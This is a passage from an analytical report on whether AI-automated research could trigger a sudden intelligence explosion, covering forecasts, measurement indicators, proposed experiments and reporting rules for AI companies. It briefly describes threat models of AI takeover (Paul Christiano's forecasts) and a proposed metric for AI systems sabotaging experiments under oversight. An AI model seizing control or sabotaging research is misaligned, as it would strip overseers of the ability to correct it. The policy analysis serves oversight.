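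Participants also said how specific test results would change their forecasts. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise from 8% to 18%, while the experts' would barely move, from 20% to 20.5%. If AI beat people on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench, neither group's forecast would change much, because many participants already expected that to happen by 2027.

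The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about what an acceleration would do to the world. For each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration.

### AI 2027 and later timelines

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail one possible future in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and readers could think of the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

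For a while, events seemed to justify later dates. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of programming three to five years later than the team's previous model had. A major reason was that they now expected AI to speed up research less in the early stages. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate the team revised to 75% in July. At 75%, reality would have been about four months behind the scenario by then.

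The forecasts then shifted back toward earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), moved the dates slightly earlier again.

The largest change came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as a system so good that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

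The team reads METR's report as showing that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, a speed-up that the scenario does not reach until about April 2027. The speed-up therefore appears to be five months early, although the other measures were still behind the scenario in July. Perhaps AI of a given ability helps researchers more than the team had assumed, or perhaps 1.7 is too high. METR estimated that progress across all developers together had become 1.4 times as fast. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone made progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

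The team's model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive in the group. Such an unlikely outcome is a reason to doubt the model and to check the measurement. Lifland and colleagues kept the model but discarded all simulated histories that did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining histories, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date was later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because this implied slower growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The team could not establish why the model had been wrong, so the model's predictions for 2027 deserve less confidence than their precise dates suggest.

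### Clark, Greenblatt and Christiano

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated about a 60% chance that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, and 30% for 2027. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, argues that AI research seldom needs a discovery like the Transformer and mostly consists of making a working system larger, seeing what breaks, and repairing it. AI was already good at many parts of this work, such as reproducing published results and speeding up training programs, so Clark thought that even uncreative systems could improve themselves, though more slowly than creative ones.

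Clark's estimate was not higher because AI had shown little creativity. One of his examples was a system based on Gemini that attempted about 700 of Erdős's problems in mathematics and produced 13 solutions, one of which the mathematicians involved found interesting. AI solved dozens of famous problems later the same year, which weakens this evidence, although ideas are easier to check in mathematics than in AI research. If full automation has not arrived by the end of 2028, Clark will conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency. His forecast is only about automation, and a model that trains its successor might not do so any faster than people would.

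AI progress has been both faster and slower than Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he wrote that there had been fairly good arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025, such as a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of just over two hours. The doubling time for time horizons had fallen from 185 days in 2024 to about 135 days, but no large jump had occurred.

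Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold for 2026. METR's main estimate for Anthropic is far above this range, and Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. If METR's lower estimate for all developers is right, AI's contribution is a speed-up of about 1.3-fold, at the top of Greenblatt's range. Whether his forecast failed depends on which METR estimate is more accurate.

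Paul Christiano defended a gradual takeoff in the older debate with Yudkowsky. In November 2026 he gave three lectures in Toronto, and Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens, and that people can no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

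The forecast most relevant to a sudden jump is in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), where Christiano gives a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He puts the risk of an actual takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). The takeover risk can be lower because such a system might not seize power, or because companies or governments might slow down first.

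### Sceptical forecasts

Ege Erdil, whose analysis of the chess program Stockfish appeared earlier, and Kokotajlo debated in late November whether an intelligence explosion before 2029 will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo put it above 50%, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He still expects fast progress, and predicts that by next year AI will beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. These predictions will be easy to check, but if they come true, that would not show that his 20% estimate was too low.

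The most detailed reply to the November forecasts is *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). Karthik Tadepalli had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. One of his objections is that the findings concern only AI research, so they should not change the mind of someone who already doubted that the gains would spread to other work.

Tadepalli's second objection is that extra experiment compute, which METR did not rule out, may explain much of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, so he thinks experiment compute has very probably grown faster than before. In the formula he borrows from Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. A company also cannot keep moving chips to experiments forever, because it has a limited number of them.

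Tadepalli also doubts the uplift that staff at Anthropic report. He calculates that if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. Similarly, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use its best AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from 2025. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff, which Tadepalli converts to an uplift of about 1.3 and an overall speed-up of 1.10 to 1.12. This question is better than asking people how many times faster they work, because it makes them weigh AI against something they value. But GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the answers leave out its contribution. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher.

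Finally, he points to Google DeepMind, which caught up with its competitors in late 2026 although many people thought its internal models were weaker. He argues that this should not have happened if help from AI determined which company led. However, Google may have made up for weaker models with more chips, and its research chief credits self-improvement for part of the gains.

Other forecasters fall in between. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the default. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

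### Why the same facts lead to different forecasts

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together researchers, forecasters and policy experts for a workshop. The resulting report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), describes four pictures of automation that participants had in mind, often without realising that others had a different one:

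- *Explosion*: AI does more and more of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and the remaining bottlenecks soon give way.
- *Fizzle*: AI does more and more of the research, but the discoveries are too small to keep the process going, and capabilities level off.
- *Amdahl's law*: AI takes over some activities, such as programming, and the activities it cannot do set the pace. (The name refers to the limit on partial automation described earlier.)
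- *Expanding pie*: whenever AI takes over some work, progress requires new kinds of work that only people can do.

All four predict that AI will do a growing share of today's research tasks, so the rise in Anthropic's automated share from 1% to 26% fits them all. Someone who expects an explosion sees a feedback loop gaining strength, while someone who expects a bottleneck sees AI finishing the tasks that are easiest to define and check and approaching the harder ones. Failures are just as ambiguous. At the time, AI models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard, which could mean that they lacked general intelligence or only that they needed better software tools.

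Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle the dispute in advance. Events in November 2026 support this conclusion. METR's findings led Lifland's team to predict a superhuman researcher within about a year but did not convince Tadepalli. The pilot survey still gives some reason to hope that evidence could narrow the disagreement, because one hypothetical result, success on month-long research projects, would have brought the two groups' medians almost together.

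In September 2026, Chan and 21 co-authors, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued that an explosion driven by software is possible and that governments should prepare for one. They gave no probability for it and called the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They wrote that AI's help with research had not yet reached the level needed to trigger an explosion but was probably getting close.

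Four authors list an AI company as an affiliation: Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), Jack Clark (Anthropic) and Anton Korinek (the University of Virginia and Anthropic). Their employers have the commercial interests discussed earlier, but the paper recommends that governments consider rules that would restrict those companies, such as mandatory reporting.

### Surprises and shared sources

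Linch (2026) notes in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that METR's finding surprised many researchers and forecasters. Their surprise is evidence that they had underestimated how much AI helps with research. Forecasters who always err in the same direction should correct for it in their next forecast, but Kokotajlo's team and Greenblatt found 2025 slower than they had thought possible or likely, and 2026 faster. Always expecting more than the forecasters do would have failed in 2025.

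Williams (2026) observes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about speed and scale. METR's surprising finding about the present supports the claim about direction much better than the claim about speed and scale.

The forecasts made in November are not independent of one another either. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their biggest source. Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though he said that earlier in the year he would have put it most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he cites the same report and thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working on the essay with him. Larsen and Greenblatt also co-wrote the workshop report. Tom Davidson, whose simple model Lifland's team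 used, co-wrote the joint paper with Clark.

If METR's estimate for Anthropic turned out to be 1.4 instead of 1.9, several of these forecasts would have to move later together. The forecasters may all be right, and well-informed people in a small field naturally read and help one another. The superforecasters in the pilot survey had fewer such ties to the field, but they gave their 8% more than a year before METR's assessment.

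## Observations that would confirm or exclude a sudden jump

Confirming a sudden jump after it has happened would be fairly easy. If three years count as several, Anthropic's models would have to gain at least 45 points on AECI in under twelve months, which is three years of progress at the old pace of about 15 points a year. The recent pace is about 29 points a year. The gain would also have to appear on other measures and come without an unusual increase in training compute. Recognising a jump in its first months, or showing that none is coming, is much harder.

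### Five indicators

The next table shows what to expect on each of the four trajectories described at the start. Its numbers are illustrative and based on the same invented totals, such as five years of overall progress in the first twelve months of a sudden jump. They are also based on the assumptions that software supplied two thirds of past progress and that training compute keeps growing as before. Chips therefore contribute a third of a year's progress in those twelve months, and software has to supply the other 4.7 years, seven times its usual contribution. The uplift figures are based on an assumption by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that the pace of software progress equals uplift to the power of 0.55.

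| Indicator | Months | Sudden jump | Constant speed-up | Earlier trend continues | Acceleration fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities index with training compute held constant, in years of ordinary software gains (partly public) | 6 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| | 12 | 7 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.2 |
| | 24 | More than 7 | 5 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Researcher uplift (partly public) | 6 | Above 10 | About 5 | Any value, without a faster index | About 5 |
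| | 12 | Above 50 | 5 or slightly more | Same | Level, or rising with less effect |
| | 24 | Hard to define, as people do little research | Slowly rising | Same | Same |
| Generation time (partly public) | 6 | Shorter each round | Shorter than in 2025 | As in 2025 | Shorter than in 2025 |
| | 12 | Probably weeks | Steady | As in 2025 | Steady |
| | 24 | Near its minimum | Steady | As in 2025 | Steady or longer |
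| Software gain per unit of experiment compute (held only by companies) | 6 | Rising | Above the 2025 level | Flat or falling | Above the 2025 level |
| | 12 | Several times the 2025 level | Steady | Flat or falling | Falling |
| | 24 | High until software nears its limits | Steady | Flat or falling | Near or below the 2025 level |
| Abilities that cannot be checked automatically (public for released models) | 6 | Clear gains in research judgement | Faster gains than in 2025 | Gains as in 2025 | Faster gains than in 2025 |
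| | 12 | Better research judgement than experts | Same | Same | Slowing |
| | 24 | Better than experts in most fields, if the gains spread | Same | Same | As in 2025 |

After six months, a constant speed-up and an acceleration that later fades look almost the same. If METR is right about Anthropic, the company has already left the earlier trend, though it could still return.

Larger training runs also raise index scores, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that Anthropic may have used an unusual amount of compute for Claude Mythos Preview. If companies published how much training compute they used, outsiders could subtract about 4.5 points for each doubling. A company could instead train a model every few months with its newest methods and the same amount of compute each time. Using a small amount would make the test cheaper, but it would miss methods that help only at large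 scale.

The two main indices are not interchangeable either, so analysts should compare each one only with its own past values. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and has few links to Epoch's public data, according to the online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

Researcher uplift is informative mainly in combination with the index, since extra labour may only make up for harder problems.

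The time between model generations is partly public because companies announce their releases. However, they seldom announce when their own researchers start using a model, which is when it can start to speed up work on the next one. If the time between generations stays long, a sudden jump is less likely but still possible, since a few very large gains could be enough.

Measuring software progress per unit of experiment compute would help most to resolve the dispute over METR's finding. Suppose a company's software progress is 2.5 times as fast as before. If its experiment compute has stayed on the old trend, each unit now yields 2.5 times as much progress. If the company has doubled experiment compute relative to that trend, each unit yields only 1.25 times as much, and most of the acceleration came from moving chips to experiments.

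Abilities that no program can check matter most for the claim about extremely superhuman general abilities. Anyone can test released models for these abilities, but skilled people must grade the results.

### An illustrative detection problem

Suppose that progress at a company has just doubled its old pace. In one case, the pace stays there. In the other, it doubles again every six months. After t years the pace in the second case is 2 · 4^t, and the total progress since the start, in years at the old pace, is:

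2 · (4^t − 1) / ln 4

The last two rows convert the totals into AECI points at 15 points per old-pace year.

| | Constant doubled pace | Pace that keeps doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in six months (years at the old pace) | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Progress in twelve months (years at the old pace) | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Points gained in six months | 15 | 22 |
| Points gained in twelve months | 30 | 65 |

After six months, the average pace is 2.0 times the old one in the first case and 2.9 times in the second. METR estimated 1.9 for Anthropic, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the error is proportionally as large here, a measured pace of 2.0 would have an interval from 1.6 to 2.9, so the faster case would remain possible. Bot Mutiny reports that different choices of method moved METR's estimate between 1.1 and 2.9. By the same proportions, a measured 2.9 could reflect a true pace anywhere from 1.7 to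 4.4. The real uncertainty would probably be larger, because METR had about a year of recent scores and six months would supply only about half as many.

An unusually large training run could also explain the difference between the two cases, which is about 7 points after six months. If doubling training compute adds 4.5 points on this index too, a run with slightly less than three times the expected compute would produce the same difference.

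After twelve months, the cases are much easier to tell apart. A measured pace of 4.3 has an interval from 3.4 to 6.4, or from 2.5 to 6.6 across different methods, and neither range includes 2.0. The gap has grown to 35 points, which would take more than 200 times the expected training compute. But by then the jump has already happened, since in the faster case the company completes its third year of progress within ten months.

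Assessments also take time. METR's study of Anthropic took about twelve weeks from start to publication. A study of the same length that began after six months would appear late in the ninth month, by which time the company would already have made about 2.5 years of progress.

The method of analysis can hide the change too. Anthropic's index measures acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to those after it. The ratio of the two slopes shows that the pace has risen, but not whether it is still rising. To tell whether it is, an analyst has to add a second bend to the line or compare recent quarters. In the faster case, the average pace over months four to six is already 3.4 times the old one, but a quarter may contain only two or three new models to measure it from.

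Internal measurements could give an earlier warning. If software efficiency normally triples every year and chips stay on trend, efficiency rises about 4-fold in six months in the constant case and 8-fold in the other case. A company that regularly repeated a standard training run would then need half as much computing to match an old result in the second case as in the first. It could measure this every week, without waiting for a new model. But one good discovery could double efficiency once, so several successive measurements would be more convincing than a single large gain.

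### Experiments that would help

Before an acceleration becomes fast, experiments could test what drives it. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who produced the most widely used estimates of r for AI, think researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data. They propose experiments on compute, scale and data.

The first experiment would randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and measure how much they discover. The budgets would have to differ enormously. The next table applies the earlier formula for combining labour and compute, with equal weights, to teams whose company has cut their compute.

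| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with a quarter of the compute | Research output with a hundredth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 30% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 2% |

The three possibilities are too similar at a quarter of the compute for a trial of ordinary size to distinguish them, but at a hundredth they differ by factors of three to five. Output near 30% at that level would favour a sudden jump or a lasting speed-up, because a large AI workforce could then make good use of a fixed supply of chips. Output near 2% would favour the earlier trend or an acceleration that fades.

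A company would lose most of the restricted teams' output for several months, although other teams could use the chips. The company would also have to keep the restricted teams from copying discoveries made elsewhere, or compute would seem less important than it is. Universities could run a cheaper version using small models, with AI agents in place of people. It could include many more teams, but it would not show what researchers need at frontier scale.

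A second experiment would restrict some teams to older AI models to measure how much AI capability increases research effort, which Cunningham and colleagues could only guess at. Their threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is a 15% increase in research effort per index point, compounded. If the newest model scores five points higher than the older one, teams using it would need to get twice as much research done on the same chips to meet that threshold. With the lower threshold of 7%, they would need to get 1.4 times as much done.

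If the two indices were equivalent, a model about two months old would be five points behind at Anthropic's recent pace. Few researchers would expect to lose half their output by going back two months, and a trial could test whether they do. If the output of similar teams typically varies by a factor of two, detecting a twofold effect would take about 16 teams in each group, and detecting a 1.4-fold effect would take almost 70. A large company could manage the smaller trial, but the larger one would slow down much of its research.

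A company would have to repeat the trial with later models to tell the trajectories apart. A growing effect per point would favour a jump, and a shrinking one an acceleration that fades. Only the company can run this experiment on its real research, and its staff might resist, as developers did in METR's trial. The restricted teams would also benefit from shared code that newer models had written, so the trial would understate the effect.

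Outside groups could run a lighter version with released models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing people alone, AI alone and mixed teams on the same research tasks. Recruiting skilled people would be expensive, and results may be hard to compare over time because participants' skill can vary from one round to the next. But where somebody has already measured people on a set of tasks, testing a new AI system on the same tasks adds little cost.

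The experiment on scale would test whether discoveries from small training runs hold up in large ones. AI systems could find improvements in small runs and record predictions of how much each would help at a hundred or a thousand times the size. The company would then check those predictions in large runs. It should also try a random sample of the methods that failed in small runs, since otherwise it would never learn whether it had missed a method as valuable as the Transformer.

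If the predictions are accurate, and become more accurate with each generation of AI, a fixed supply of chips is less of an obstacle and a jump is more likely. If methods that matter at scale keep failing small tests, a continuation of the earlier trend or a fading acceleration is more likely. Ten tests at a hundredth of a main run's size would cost a tenth as much as the main run. Ho and Whitfill concede that testing at full scale requires a full training run, which only a few companies can afford. Governments could pay for tests at intermediate sizes.

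The least expensive proposal is to measure how much of the progress came from data. Researchers would do four small training runs, one for each combination of old or new methods with old or new data. A university could do this, but the results might apply only to models of that size. Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely if better data were the main source of progress. That inference would depend on where the data came from, because AI systems can quickly generate and filter programming exercises but cannot speed up a clinical trial.

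### Why a jump is hard to rule out

A single sudden jump at one company would settle the question, but evidence against a jump always leaves open the possibility of a later one. Slow progress during partial automation and low estimates of r from past research are therefore weak evidence against a jump.

A jump within a particular period is easier to exclude. Making three years of progress in twelve months requires an average of three times the usual pace. If a company makes only one year of progress in the first six months, it needs four times the usual pace for the rest. If it has made 1.5 years of progress after nine months, it needs six times the usual pace. The jump becomes less and less likely within that period, but it could still happen in a twelve-month period that starts later.

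Near-complete automation of research without a further rise in the pace of progress would come closest to ruling out a sudden jump in general. Suppose AI does 99% of the research at a leading company, several generations of models have passed since it reached that level, and progress is still only twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025. If the remaining human work were the only limit, progress could be a hundred times as fast, so something else must be holding it back, such as a shortage of experiments or harder problems.

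Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's figures to near-full automation by the end of 2027. If that happened and the pace of progress then stayed level for a year, the case for a software-driven jump would be much weaker by the end of 2028.

Several other explanations would still need checking. People might do only 1% of the work but delay the rest, which would show up in records of how long AI-written results wait for approval. The 99% might refer to the tasks of 2026, while people had since moved on to new kinds of work. The company or a government might have deliberately slowed the research, for example by requiring a waiting period before a new model can help develop the next one. More chips or a new approach to AI could still start a jump later.

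Outsiders can test a rival explanation of recent progress sooner. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes the faster growth in time horizons partly to companies' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning. Time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and can no longer expand so fast. The time horizons that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November were still doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. A fall back towards threefold growth in 2027, while AI did more and more of the research, would favour the earlier trend or a fading acceleration. Continued tenfold growth would count against the reinforcement learning explanation, but would not by itself be evidence of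 a jump.

### What companies could measure

Most of the useful evidence is inside AI companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics for automated AI research. Several concern human oversight, including one for how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments. The metrics in this table are the most directly relevant to a sudden jump.

| Metric | Possible sign of a jump | Main difficulty |
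|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | The fall becomes steeper every quarter | Larger training runs can produce some of the same gains |
| How researchers spend their time, recorded by software | People move from doing research to directing and reviewing it | Time spent is a poor measure of output, and staff may object to the tracking |
| Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Fewer people produce the same or faster progress | Companies may keep hiring until people are no longer the bottleneck |
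| Division of compute between activities | A growing share goes to running AI researchers | Companies need a system for classifying their compute use |
| Compute as a share of research spending | The share rises as AI replaces staff | It also rises when a company simply buys more chips |

Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend using the metrics together because none is reliable alone. For example, a rising share of compute for AI researchers shows that a company is using more AI labour, but only a measure of progress can show whether that labour achieves anything.

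Better estimates of r also depend on data showing how companies divide their spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, as Chan and colleagues explain in their paper on an intelligence explosion. Outsiders have had to guess these shares.

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily publish some figures, including measures of productivity and of how staff use AI agents. But neither has said what values would lead it to limit its research, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Anthropic's safety policy does contain a threshold for a doubled pace of progress, but the company itself estimates whether it has crossed that threshold, and its published metrics do not determine the answer.

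### Reporting laws and outside inspectors

Chan and colleagues find that current reporting frameworks either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify which indicators to report. These frameworks include California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, all from 2025. A government therefore cannot count on them for comparable figures on uplift, generation time or experiment compute.

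Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring AI companies to submit standard reports to them and to outside auditors. The reports would cover what might hold back an intelligence explosion, how much research AI has automated, how fast capabilities are improving, and how people oversee the AI systems. The strictest rules would apply to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or above some threshold. That threshold would be hard to set, because a low one would burden companies that pose little risk and a high one could miss the start of a jump.

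Standard reports filed once or twice a year would be too slow, because the company in the example above goes from a doubled pace to three years of progress in less than ten months. Chan and colleagues also propose placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some companies. They compare this with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and with the federal agency that supervises national banks. A resident inspector could see weekly efficiency measurements and would not have to negotiate access for every study. But inspectors who stay with one company for years may become too sympathetic to it, and governments would have to compete with AI companies for people who understand the work.

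Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments could combine confidential figures into industry-wide totals. This helps protect trade secrets but could conceal a sudden acceleration at one company. If one of four equally weighted companies starts progressing five times as fast and the other three do not speed up, the average speedup is only twofold. Governments would therefore need to see each company's figures, even if they published only the average. With so few companies, each could also learn a good deal about its rivals by subtracting its own figure from the total.

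### Whether to release the redacted evidence

METR's assessment of Anthropic has led to a political dispute over access. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) repeats the company's concern about helping other developers but accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. White calls this a trade-off that the company is still assessing.

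Byrne replied the same day, 4 December, in a letter with the same title. Byrne (2026) accepts that there is a case for not publishing sensitive material, but argues that Anthropic can still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. In the United States, Mowshowitz has endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena the evidence.

The best argument for the redactions is that full publication could cause some of the acceleration people are worried about. If METR's evidence shows which methods made Anthropic faster, competitors could copy them within weeks. Companies might also refuse to let evaluators in again, since METR's access was voluntary, and a redacted assessment is more informative than none.

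A company with a financial stake chose which evidence to publish, and readers cannot check what caused the acceleration or how likely it is to continue.

Confidential disclosure to legislators would address the objection about competitors better than the one about verification. A committee can question a company and hire advisers, but outside researchers still could not test the analysis, and a leak would be hard to reverse. Anthropic could also publish some results without the methods behind them. For instance, a quarterly chart of software efficiency relative to early 2024 would show whether progress was still accelerating without revealing how the company achieved it. Anthropic could release older evidence after a year or so, when competitors would gain less from it.

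According to White, in the first week of December Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Enforcing such a limit would require an agreed measure of speed and someone outside the company who is allowed to check it.
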